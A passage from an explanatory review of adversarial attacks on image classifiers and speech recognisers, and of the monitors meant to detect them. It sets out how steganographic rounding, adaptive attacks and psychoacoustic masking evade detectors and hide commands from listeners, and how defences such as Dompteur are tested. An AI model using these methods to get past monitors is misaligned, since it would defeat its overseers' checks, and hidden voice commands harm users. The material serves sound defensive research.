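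In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) tested both attacks and detectors on 18,000 ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, keeping 1,000 for testing. Their main target was EfficientNet-b0, a recent classifier at the time, which labelled 82.8% of clean images correctly. They attacked only the images it got right, and assumed the attacker knew everything about the classifier.

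For the monitor, they chose SRNet, a deep network designed for steganalysis, and set its threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. They trained it on 15,651 pairs of original and attacked images, using only a one-step attack. SRNet nevertheless detected between 93.3% and 94.8% of the images from four different attacks. The mean distortion of these attacks ranged from 84 to 286, but the detection rate hardly changed.

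These distortions are Euclidean distances in brightness steps. Changing every value in an image of this size by one step would give a distance of 388, so 84 corresponds to a typical change of only about a fifth of a step. An image file can't store a fifth of a step, because its pixel values are whole numbers. Many attacks produce images with fractional values that no longer fool the classifier after ordinary rounding (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2022, *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*).

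The attacker therefore must decide how to round each value, and Bonnet and colleagues used this decision to make the perturbation harder to detect. For every pixel value, their method considers two or four whole numbers close to the change the original attack calculated. It chooses among them by weighing estimated detectability against the effect on the classifier, and looks for the weighting that gives the lowest detectability while the classifier still gives a wrong answer.

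They compared several ways of setting the cost, including the variance formula above and a scheme called GINA. GINA starts from the same kind of cost but also coordinates the changes. It works through the image in twelve interleaved sets of pixel values, four for each colour, and cuts the cost of a change to a ninth if that change goes in the same direction as the changes already made around it.

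The table shows results for attacks on EfficientNet-b0. All rows start from the same attack, and the baseline rounds its values to keep the distortion small.

| Rounding method | Mean distortion | Fools the classifier | Detected by SRNet | Fools both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.9% |
| Variance cost, four choices per value | 114 | 88.2% | 82.6% | 15.3% |
| GINA, two choices per value | 168 | 88.0% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
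| GINA, four choices per value | 232 | 88.2% | 20.7% | 69.9% |

The last column multiplies the share of attacks that fool the classifier by the share that SRNet misses. For the baseline this is 0.880 × 0.067, or 5.9%, and for the least detectable version it is 0.882 × 0.793, or 69.9%. This assumes that SRNet misses successful attacks as often as it misses attacked images in general. The paper's text attributes the 69.9% to GINA with two choices per value, but the detection rates in its table give 49.1% for that version and 69.9% for the version with four.

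The least detectable version of the attack had almost three times the mean distortion of the baseline, but its detection rate was more than three quarters lower. It fooled the classifier as often as the baseline did. It would have looked worse than the baseline if only distortion had been measured.

The variance cost alone lowered the detection rate by about 11 percentage points, a small part of this improvement. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from the coordination that GINA adds. If two neighbouring pixels both rise by one step, the difference between them stays the same, so a monitor that relies on such differences has less to detect. A smooth ripple passed Corbino's monitor for much the same reason.

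A second monitor, based on a colour version of SRM, detected 81.2% of the baseline images but only 3.8% of those from the least detectable version. It flagged 5% of clean images, so it was useless against that version. Like the monitor of Liu and colleagues, it combined hand-designed features with a statistical classifier. A general rule for making changes inconspicuous was enough to fool it, so the attacker did not need to calculate how to do so.

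Attackers can also make coordinated changes without trying to hide them. Schöttle and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that its developers had trained on adversarial examples, and found these attacks much harder to detect than attacks on an ordinary classifier. At a maximum change of 0.20, their monitor caught every attack on the ordinary classifier but only 0.9% of those on the retrained one. The attacks on the retrained classifier changed the pixels more uniformly, so the altered values stayed closer to those predicted from neighbouring pixels.

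Bonnet and colleagues also attacked a version of EfficientNet trained with adversarial images. The baseline attack fooled it 71.8% of the time, at a mean distortion of 112. With GINA and four choices per value, the mean distortion rose to 243, but SRNet's detection rate fell from 87.5% to 14.2%. This attack fooled both EfficientNet and SRNet 61.7% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the baseline. Using the more robust classifier made the attacker's task somewhat harder, but did little to help SRNet detect the attack.

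It is less certain whether people would notice the larger changes. Bonnet and colleagues judged them imperceptible from example images, including the two most distorted that still escaped SRNet, but did not test this with viewers. Their judgement is plausible, because a distance of 232 corresponds to a typical change of 0.6 steps per value, and most people in Redgrave and Czajka's study missed changes of one or two steps in bird photographs. However, those photographs contained ordinary perturbations. Coordinated changes form small patches of slightly shifted colour, and the eye may respond to them differently.

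### Training the detector on the new changes

SRNet missed four fifths of the images with steganographic changes, but it had not been trained on any. A defender who expected such attacks could add examples to the training set, an experiment that Bonnet and colleagues left to future work. Their follow-up, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, also found steganographic costs effective for the attacker, but it describes the perturbations as "less statistically detectable", whereas the earlier paper called them undetectable.

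Most of the evidence on retraining comes from steganography. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples*, studied hiding messages in images so that the changes also act as an adversarial perturbation against the steganalyst's network. Such images fool detectors that have not trained on them, but detectors trained on them can catch them easily. Some schemes of this kind, however, also weaken detectors whose designers had prepared for them.

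More recent detectors have done very well on hiding methods that they trained on. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on twelve ways of hiding pictures or text in an image. One of these, DeepMIH, changed pixel values by only 1.3 steps on average and made almost no difference on the perceptual measure LPIPS. The two best detectors still had F1 scores of 0.997 and 0.999 against it. The F1 score combines missed detections with false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

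SRNet scored only 0.447 in the same test, even though Sun and colleagues had trained it on DeepMIH images. So although SRNet was among the best monitors in 2020, it is a weak standard for what a defender could do now. The comparison with adversarial perturbations isn't exact, because DeepMIH hides a whole picture inside another, and its average change is at least twice that of the least detectable attack in Bonnet and colleagues' test.

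Training was also quick, taking half an hour or less for each detector. It is harder for the defender to know which examples to train on. When Sun and colleagues tested detectors on hiding methods absent from their training data, performance collapsed. A retrained monitor would probably score higher than SRNet's 20.7% against the GINA changes, but that improvement might not carry over to the next scheme.

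Attackers have not solved the problem either. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2026) still treats getting visually indistinguishable adversarial images past detectors as difficult.

### How much room people leave

If less detectable changes tend to be larger, an attacker can keep reducing detectability only while people tolerate the extra distortion. The table gives the least detectable attack in the sky and grass example as the limit on squared distortion, which stands for what people notice, shrinks. The example again assumes that two one-step changes in the grass have the same effect on the classifier as one in the sky.

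| Squared distortion that people accept | Changes in the sky | Changes in the grass | Detectability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Less than 5 | – | – | No attack works |

With a distortion limit of 10 or more, the attacker can put every change in the grass, so staying imperceptible to humans does not make the monitor any harder to evade. Below 10, the two constraints conflict. The attacker has to replace pairs of changes in the grass with single changes in the sky, which reduces the distortion but makes the perturbation easier for the monitor to detect.

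An attacker can probably distort an image more than this example suggests before real viewers notice. People also find small changes harder to see in busy texture than on a smooth surface, so the same distortion is less noticeable in the grass. A viewer who has no original for comparison will accept even more distortion. In the ImageNet photographs, the attacker could almost triple the distortion and remain unnoticed, as far as example images can show.

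Whether an attacker can hide a perturbation also depends on how strong it has to be. Someone hiding a short message can confine the changes to the noisiest parts of a photograph, but a longer message spills over into smoother areas. *Cover-Parameterised Multichannel Hybrid Steganography* (2025) tested this with three detectors. At 0.10 and 0.20 bits of hidden data per pixel, they did little better than chance, with one scoring 51.4% and 50.5% respectively. At 0.40 bits per pixel, their accuracy was no longer close to chance. Similarly, a classifier that is harder to fool requires a stronger perturbation, which can also spill over into smoother areas.

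Handwritten digits leave very little room to hide a change, since most of the image is flat black. The retrained digit classifier also resisted changes of up to about 0.3, or 77 brightness steps, far more than a person would overlook on black. Schöttle and colleagues' monitor caught only 5% of the attacks at that size, but the classifier still labelled most of the images correctly. At 0.40, where the classifier failed, the monitor caught 85%. Together, the classifier and monitor handled at least 96% of the attacked digits correctly at every size tested, although the attacker did not try to evade the monitor.

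## Attackers who know the monitor

Feature squeezing, which compares a model's predictions before and after simplifying an image, detected most attacks in its original tests. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested it again on ImageNet photographs, with the monitor set to flag 10% of clean images. It caught 73.7% of attacked images when the attacker ignored the monitor. When the attacker took the monitor into account, it caught at most 0.2%, far less than the share of clean images it flagged.

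Knowing about a monitor can't make an attacker worse off, because the ordinary attack is still available. A monitor's true positive rate on ordinary attacks is therefore the highest rate a defender can expect against attackers who know about it, and the actual rate may be far lower. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* re-tested ten monitors and found that attackers could evade all of them, even without knowing the monitors' exact parameters.

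### Two goals in one objective

An attacker who knows the monitor wants the model to err and the anomaly score to stay low. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, combine the two goals in a weighted sum, which the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\;(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{model}}(x+\delta)+\gamma\,L_{\text{monitor}}(x+\delta)$$

The model loss is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants, and the monitor loss is low when the input looks normal to the monitor. The weight *γ* runs from 0, where the attacker minimizes only the model loss, to 1, where the attacker minimizes only the monitor loss. The limit on how noticeable *δ* can be to people still applies separately.

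Whether the goals conflict depends on how the two losses change with the input. Suppose an attacker can move an image in only two directions, drawn as right and up on a sheet of paper, and the distance moved is the size of the perturbation. Each unit to the right lowers the model loss by 1, and one unit is enough to make the model err. Moving up doesn't affect the model. A clean image normally starts below the alarm threshold, so the attacker only has to avoid raising the monitor loss. The table shows what this requires for four invented monitors.

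| Monitor loss per unit right | Monitor loss per unit up | Shortest successful move | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.6 | Falls by 0.8 | 1 right | 1 |
| Rises by 0.6 | Falls by 0.8 | 1 right, 0.75 up | 1.25 |
| Rises by 0.96 | Falls by 0.28 | 1 right, 3.43 up | 3.57 |
| Rises by 1 | No change | None | – |

Against the first monitor, fooling the model also makes the image look more normal. Against the second and third, moving right to fool the model makes the image look less normal, but the attacker can offset this by also moving up. Only the last monitor rules out an attack altogether.

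Because of the conflict, the attacker needs a larger perturbation, which people may notice. If they noticed any move longer than 2 units, the attacker could evade the second monitor unnoticed, but not the third. A monitor that an attacker could evade with a large enough change can therefore still be effective when people are also watching. Real images have thousands of directions instead of two, so the attacker has many more ways to compensate, and a conflict as complete as the one in the last row is unlikely.

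The weight *γ* also affects the result. If the attacker descends the weighted sum, a *γ* below 0.375 raises the second monitor's loss, and a *γ* above 0.625 moves the image left, away from the error. For the third monitor, the usable range is only about 0.49 to 0.51. A defender who tries a few weights could easily miss this range and conclude that the monitor is robust.

### A monitor designed to create a conflict

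Yu and colleagues built a monitor intended to make the attacker's goals conflict. It relies on two seemingly contradictory properties of natural photographs. A photograph usually lies very close to a region that the model misclassifies, so a deliberate search quickly finds an adversarial perturbation. But such regions fill so little of the space around the photograph that random noise rarely lands in one.

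The monitor has a test for each property, and a natural photograph should pass both. The noise test adds random noise to the input and raises an alarm if the class probabilities change a lot. The boundary test runs its own attack on the input, counts the optimisation steps needed to reach another class, and raises an alarm if there are too many.

Suppose again that an attacker has changed a photograph of a dog until the model answers "cat". After an ordinary attack, a little noise can change the answer back to "dog", so the image fails the noise test. The attacker can prevent this by pushing the image deeper into the "cat" region. The monitor then needs many steps to move it out of that region, so the image fails the boundary test.

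An experiment with 1,000 ImageNet photographs seemed to confirm this. When Yu and colleagues designed the attack to pass the noise test, the attacked images' scores on that test began to overlap with those of clean photographs after about 100 steps. At almost the same point, the attacked images began to need more steps than clean ones to reach another class. Yu and colleagues concluded that the attacker faced a "fundamental trade-off".

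They then let an attacker with full knowledge target the model and every part of the monitor at once. The table shows the share of attacked images the monitor flagged under three versions of one attack, which differ in how much each optimisation step changes the image. The false positive rate is 20% in every column.

| Movement per step | Noise test alone | Boundary test alone | Whole monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
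| Small | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Large | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, it got worse at passing the boundary test. The combined monitor sometimes did worse than the better of these two tests alone, because all its tests had to share the 20% false-alarm allowance. The monitor also included a second boundary test, for the nearest class of any kind, which caught almost none of these images.

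The monitor's lowest detection rate across six attacks was 49%. At a false positive rate of 10%, it was 26.4%. Both figures are poor by the standards of ordinary tests, but far better than the near-zero rates of feature squeezing against an informed attacker. The same monitor caught at least 97.6% of attacks by people who did not know about it, at a false positive rate of 5% and with changes of up to about 8 brightness steps.

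The monitor took about five seconds to check a clean photograph, and Yu and colleagues advised against using it on small images such as those in CIFAR-10, which have the two properties to a lesser degree. However, the attacker could change each pixel value by about 25 steps, which often left visible distortion. This is more freedom than an attacker who wants to stay hidden would realistically have.

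Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined the monitor in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They found perturbed images that reduced the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to below 1%, and the monitor detected none of the attacks.

The trade-off was therefore not fundamental. Yu and colleagues had shown that meeting all the goals at once was hard for one attack, which doesn't prove that no attack could do it. In the two-direction sketch, their monitor belongs in the second or third row, not the fourth as they had assumed. Natural photographs pass both tests, and nothing in the design prevented a misclassified image from passing them too. Monitors that compare a model's answers on related tasks also rely on an expected conflict, so they need the same scrutiny.

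### What a strong detection claim implies

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives defenders a way to check whether a claim that a monitor is robust is believable before somebody breaks the monitor. The paper proves that anyone with a robust monitor could also build a robust classifier, although it would be too slow to be practical.

A monitored model is robust on a photograph, up to a distance *ε*, if it labels the clean photograph correctly without raising an alarm and, for every altered version within *ε*, either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Tramèr uses such a model to construct a classifier that never raises an alarm and correctly labels every version within *ε*/2.

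Suppose *ε* is 8 brightness steps and an attacker has changed a photograph of a dog by up to 4. The new classifier first runs the monitored model on the attacked image. If there is no alarm, the classifier keeps the model's label, which must be correct because the attacked image is within 8 steps of the original. If there is an alarm, the classifier searches the images within 4 steps of the attacked one for an image that raises no alarm, and uses that image's label.

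The search always finds an image, because the original photograph is within 4 steps and raises no alarm. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original. The monitored model would have raised an alarm if its label for that image were wrong, so the label must be "dog". The same rule applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

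The search makes the classifier impractical, because a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels can have up to 9³⁰⁷² versions within 4 steps, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the slow classifier needs no more training data than the monitor did. Researchers had evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and Tramèr knew of no way to gain robustness by using more computation.

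Readers can therefore compare a claim about a monitor with the best known classifier at half the distance. Suppose that designers report 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8 steps, counting alarms on attacked images as successes. This implies a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4 steps, but the best one at the time reached about 79%. Either the designers have found a much better classifier, or their attack was too weak.

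Few papers report this robust accuracy directly, but it has a simple lower bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\ge\;1-\text{false positive rate}-\text{missed attacks}-\text{errors on clean inputs}$$

Tramèr applied the bound to 14 published monitors, assuming their reported results held against every attack. The results for 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best known one. The density monitor of Miller and colleagues implied at least 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Feature squeezing on ImageNet implied 67%, compared with 54% for the best classifier. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, which is the most likely explanation for these results.

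Yu and colleagues' monitor was also barely among the twelve. Its false-alarm rate of 20% and missed-attack rate of 51%, together with the classifier's ordinary errors, left a robust accuracy of at least 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier. The check would have given little warning that the monitor would fail. Another monitor, by Roth and colleagues, passed the check with 66%, compared with 79% for the best classifier, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated it too. Although the check can expose implausible claims, a claim that passes can still be wrong.

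The theorem also holds in reverse, so a robust classifier at *ε*/2 gives a slow but robust monitor at *ε*. Adding an alarm roughly doubles the size of perturbation a system can withstand, unless slow computation helps. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 steps, and a monitored classifier had 37% for changes of up to 8. The provable monitor based on the distance to a class boundary also fits, because Tramèr's measure counts its false alarms on clean images as errors.

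The check can't be applied to papers that summarise a monitor only by its AUC, the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, because AUC can't be converted into a robust accuracy. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, which replace one area of an image, because its proof adds two distances and patch sizes don't add up in this way. If one small patch covers the top left corner and another covers the bottom right, a single patch would have to cover nearly the whole image to make both changes.

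### Recent tests by defenders

Designers now often attack their own monitors. Dompteur, which presents a speech recogniser that discards sound people cannot hear, also reports attacks on its own system. SpaNN and GraphRectify are two recent examples from vision. Tramèr's check only partly applies to them, because SpaNN detects patches and GraphRectify reports mainly AUC.

SpaNN looks for adversarial patches in the activations of a network's first layer. Many earlier monitors look for areas where the activations exceed a fixed level, which an attacker can try to stay under. SpaNN applies 20 levels and records how the number and spread of the strongly active areas change from one level to the next. A small network turns these measurements into an anomaly score. On photographs of pedestrians, SpaNN classified 90% of images correctly when half were clean and half contained a single patch that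 had fooled the model.

For the informed attack, Byrd Victorica and colleagues computed patches to hide people from a person detector. They used the weighted sum with seven values of *γ* from 0 to 0.95 and computed five patches for each value. The two goals conflicted in this attack, since patches that were better at evading SpaNN were worse at hiding people. Once the patches began to evade SpaNN, their effect on the person detector fell faster than SpaNN's true positive rate.

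The test is not fully conclusive. Only two of the seven weights were above 0.1, so it could have missed a narrow range of successful weights between them. The true positive rate also includes patches that failed to fool the model, so comparing it with the attack's success rate doesn't show how often the same patch both worked and escaped detection. The patches were also in plain view, so the attacker did not have to hide them from people.

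The same patches provided stronger evidence about two older monitors, Jedi and Themis. Byrd Victorica and colleagues had not designed the patches to evade either monitor, yet detection rates fell well below those that the designers of Jedi and Themis had reported for informed attackers. The designers' own tests had evidently been too weak. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on training models to resist physical attacks, also warns that informed attackers may get around existing defences, and describes training on attacked examples as the widely recognised remedy.

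*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses a different problem. Operators lose a monitor when they replace the model it was trained on. The method keeps the core of the old monitor and trains a small part that adapts the new model's activations to it. The tests covered three image collections and three replacements of one network by another, with different amounts of training data. All four attacks targeted both the model and the monitor, with changes of up to 8 steps. Including repeats and comparison methods, the tests produced 2,700 results.

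The transferred monitor had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for monitors trained from scratch on the new model. At a fixed threshold, it correctly classified 70.8% of images as clean or attacked, compared with 66.5% for the monitors trained from scratch. The attacks reduced the model's accuracy from 85% to about 9%. With only 1% of the training data, the monitor trained from scratch did better, with an AUC of 0.789 compared with 0.764 for the transferred monitor.

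Tramèr's bound gives a rough idea of how strong these results are. If half of the test images were attacked, an accuracy of 70.8% means the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks total about 58%. Adding the model's 15% error rate on clean images brings the total to about 73%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 27%. Averages over three image collections don't compare exactly with results on one, but this is far below the 79% that CIFAR-10 classifiers had reached at half the distance by 2021, so the claim is believable.

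The results for the individual attacks still suggest that a better attack exists. The monitor's AUC was 0.836 for an attack with a single step and 0.912 for one with 100 steps. A longer search for images that look normal to the monitor should make them harder to detect, but here it made them easier to detect. Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave fooling the model and evading the monitor the same fixed weight in every test, so the longer attack may have kept raising the model's loss long after the model was fooled, even when this made the images look less normal to the monitor. Tests with other weights would show whether this is the reason. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also call for stronger attacks and other kinds of perturbation.

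### How to test a monitor

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, report that others quickly show most proposed defences to be wrong, and they attribute much of this to the difficulty of testing security. In 2017, hardly any designers tested their defences against an informed attacker. By 2020 nearly all did, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they examined with stronger attacks.

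Designers should test a monitor against attacks built after the monitor is complete. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been fully specified. If the designers then change the monitor to stop that attack, they need to test it against a new attack that takes the change into account. Otherwise they have only shown that the monitor stops an attack they already knew.

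Tramèr and colleagues advise designing the attack by hand for the specific monitor and keeping it as simple as possible, since a complicated attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Reusing an attack that defeated an earlier monitor is useful only as a first check, because it is always possible to build a weak defence that stops one particular attack.

The designers should also count the worst result for each input across all attacks. Suppose one attack evades a monitor on 40 of 100 images and a second attack evades it on 40, 10 of which are the same. The average success rate is 40%, but an attacker who can choose between the attacks for each image succeeds on 70%.

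The false positive rate has to be realistic. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* suggests that a defender would probably need a rate well below 1%, whereas Yu and colleagues' monitor caught half of the attacks at a rate of 20%. Reporting the robust accuracy is also useful because it lets others apply Tramèr's check.

If the attack must also go unnoticed by people, the test has to include human viewers as well. Limiting changes to 8 steps, as in the GraphRectify tests, is no substitute, since most people in Redgrave and Czajka's study noticed changes of that size.

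## Speech: removing what people cannot hear

Engineers have a better measure of what people notice in sound than researchers have for images, where no exact measure exists and norms are a poor substitute. Formats such as MP3 make recordings smaller by using a model of hearing, based on listening experiments, to discard sounds that listeners cannot hear. Attackers have used the same model to decide where to hide a perturbation, and defenders can use it to remove the inaudible parts of a recording, where a perturbation could be hidden, before a speech recogniser processes it.

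### What listeners miss

Engineers measure sound level in decibels (dB), where each extra 10 dB means ten times the energy. The hearing threshold is the lowest level at which a person can hear a given frequency in otherwise quiet surroundings. This threshold is much higher for very low and very high frequencies, and people cannot hear ultrasound at all.

Other sounds raise the threshold of hearing. In frequency masking, a loud sound hides weaker ones at nearby frequencies. For example, a 60 dB tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a faint tone at 1,100 hertz that a listener would otherwise hear. In temporal masking, a loud sound hides weaker ones at the same frequency shortly afterwards, because hearing takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover. It also masks sounds just before it, but much less.

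To calculate the masking threshold for a whole recording, a program cuts it into short overlapping slices and computes the energy at each frequency in each slice. Each of these values is a time-frequency component with its own threshold. Loud, busy music has high thresholds and can hide a lot, while a pause between two words can hide very little. Similarly, grass in a photograph hides changes better than sky does, but the masking threshold describes what people notice, not what a statistical test can detect.

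### Hiding a command under other sounds

In a typical attack on speech recognition, a person hears one sentence and the recogniser transcribes another that the attacker chose. Early attacks limited how much each point in the sound wave could change, just as attacks on images limit how much each pixel can change. This spreads quiet noise evenly over the recording, and people can hear it in the pauses.

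Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the masking thresholds from MP3 coding instead. Their attack changed a recording step by step so that Kaldi, a widely used open-source speech recogniser, would transcribe it as the attacker's sentence. It made smaller changes wherever the perturbation came close to the threshold. They fed the files directly into the recogniser, without playing them through a loudspeaker.

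The attack's success was measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the attacker's intended sentence. A lower rate means a more successful attack, and the rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words. After 500 steps, the rate was 2% with no masking limit, 36% when the perturbation could exceed the threshold by 20 dB, and 138% when the attack aimed to stay below the threshold everywhere.

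Staying inaudible therefore made the attack harder, mainly by slowing it down. When Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps, at least 91 of 100 attacks succeeded in every setting they tried, and 98 of 100 in the best one. Even with the strictest limit, the final perturbations exceeded the threshold in places.

In a soundproofed room, 22 people wearing headphones wrote down what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the attacked ones, and nobody made out a hidden command. But people can miss a command and still notice that a recording sounds odd. In a separate test, 27 people rated the sound quality of different versions of the same recording. They rated masked attacks clearly higher than unmasked ones, but usually rated the original higher still. These listeners could compare the versions directly, which the victim of an attack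 normally could not.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to an inaudible attack. They targeted Lingvo, a recogniser that consists of a single neural network. The attack first found a small perturbation that produced the chosen sentence, then reshaped it to reduce a penalty for audible sound:

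$$\text{penalty}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\big)$$

Here *K* is the number of frequencies, *p_δ(k)* is the level of the perturbation at frequency *k*, and *θ_x(k)* is the masking threshold of the original recording at that frequency. If the threshold is 40 dB, a perturbation of 35 dB adds nothing to the sum and one of 46 dB adds 6. A perturbation can therefore be fairly strong without penalty if the original sound is loud enough to mask it.

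The speech recognizer transcribed all 1,000 attacked recordings exactly as the attacker intended. Qin and colleagues then gave each of 80 people one of three listening tasks and compared the results with those for an earlier attack that limited the maximum change to the audio.

| Task | Clean recording | Masked attack | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that a single recording contained noise | 19% | 23% | 66% |
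| Judged it identical to the clean recording | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. But when people heard the clean and masked versions one after the other, 66% of their answers correctly picked the clean one as more natural, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The masked perturbations were therefore close to imperceptible to someone who heard a recording once, but easier to notice for someone who could compare it with the original.

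The success rate of these attacks fell to zero in simulated rooms with echoes. Qin and colleagues made a version that tolerated echoes and succeeded about half the time, but 83% of listeners heard noise in it, compared with 6% for clean recordings in the same test. They had not yet made the attack work through a real loudspeaker and microphone.

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played masked attacks through a portable loudspeaker and recorded them with a laptop. The best one produced the intended sentence in four of ten attempts. It still sounded like noise in the recording, although Protopopov did not run a formal listening test. The same attack without masking never produced the exact sentence, even though Protopopov had expected masking to weaken the attack. The masked version took more than eleven times as long to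 compute, which may explain the improvement.

Attacks on audio files still use masking. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses it in attacks on programs that remove background noise from speech, and tests perturbations that are allowed to exceed the masking threshold by 0 to 40 dB.

### Dompteur

Since attackers use MP3's model of hearing, an obvious defence is to convert every recording to MP3 before recognition. When Schönherr and colleagues tried this on their attacked recordings, the conversion garbled the attacker's sentence but did not restore the original. They expected that training a recogniser on MP3 recordings would only move its weakness into the audible range. That would still help if people are listening, because the attacker could no longer exploit the weakness unnoticed.

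*DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a defence. Dompteur is a version of Kaldi that deletes inaudible sound before recognising speech. It is designed to make attacks loud enough for people to notice, rather than to eliminate them. It does not raise an alarm, so it is not an input monitor.

The filter compares each time-frequency component with the masking threshold plus a margin:

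$$T(n,k)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if } S(n,k)\le H(n,k)+\Phi\\ S(n,k)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*S(n,k)* is the component at frequency *k* in slice *n*, *H(n,k)* is the masking threshold there, *T(n,k)* is what the recogniser receives, and *Φ* is the margin in decibels. At *Φ* = 0, the filter deletes only sounds that the hearing model classifies as inaudible. A larger margin also deletes faint sounds that people can hear. Dompteur also removes everything below 200 hertz and above 7,000 hertz, because human speech lies mainly between about 300 and 5,000 hertz.

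The table shows the calculation for five components in the same slice, with invented levels.

| Component | Level | Masking threshold | Φ = 0 | Φ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud part of a vowel | 60 dB | 35 dB | Kept | Kept |
| Faint part of the same vowel | 40 dB | 32 dB | Kept | Deleted |
| Perturbation below the threshold | 28 dB | 32 dB | Deleted | Deleted |
| Perturbation slightly above it | 38 dB | 32 dB | Kept | Deleted |
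| Perturbation well above it | 50 dB | 32 dB | Kept | Kept |

With a 12 dB margin, a perturbation at these frequencies has to exceed 44 dB to reach the recogniser, so it is well within the audible range. However, the recogniser also loses the faint part of the vowel.

The filter does not guarantee that every working attack is audible. Suppose an attacker adds 34 dB of sound at the same time and frequency as the loud part of the vowel. This is below the 35 dB threshold, so the hearing model predicts that nobody will notice it. But the filter receives only the combined sound, which is still about 60 dB, so it keeps the perturbation along with the vowel, whatever the margin. Only an experiment can show whether such small changes to loud sounds are enough for an attack.

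Filtering an ordinary recogniser's input is not enough, because the recogniser was trained on unfiltered speech. When Eisenhofer and colleagues removed the inaudible components from normal recordings, Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. They concluded that Kaldi had been using sounds that people cannot hear, although the rate may also have risen because Kaldi had not been trained on filtered speech. Dompteur, which they trained on filtered speech, had a word error rate of 6.10% on filtered recordings and 6.33% on unfiltered ones.

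### The test against an informed attacker

Eisenhofer and colleagues first ran the 2018 masked attack on Dompteur without adapting it, and it never succeeded. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the recogniser and the filter, and set no limit on how loud the perturbation could be. They ran this attack on 50 recordings of about five seconds each, using a target sentence that was easy to insert. For each recording, they tried four step sizes and kept the quietest perturbation that succeeded.

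The table gives the average signal-to-noise ratio of the successful attacks. This ratio compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation in short segments, so a lower number means a louder perturbation. Below 0 dB, the perturbation has more energy than the speech.

| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.80 dB |
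| Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.85 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2 | −13.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

Deleting only the inaudible components stopped none of the attacks. The protection came from the margin, *Φ*, but raising it from 0 to 14 dB also increased Dompteur's word error rate on normal speech from 6.10% to 7.83%, or about one more error in every 58 words. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12 dB against an attacker with full knowledge.

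The paper's main result is that Dompteur increased the noise in successful attacks by 24.33 dB. The average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 8.71 dB for masked attacks on Kaldi to −15.62 dB for attacks on Dompteur at *Φ* = 12. The perturbation had about a seventh of the speech's energy on Kaldi and about 36 times its energy on Dompteur. However, the Dompteur average comes from only two successful attacks. At *Φ* = 0, where every attack succeeded, the increase was 5.35 dB.

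The attacker could also start from recordings without speech. At *Φ* = 12, only 5 of 50 attacks on bird sounds and 3 of 50 on music succeeded. With no margin (*Φ* = 0), all 50 attacks on music succeeded, with slightly less noise than unmasked attacks on ordinary Kaldi, which has no filter.

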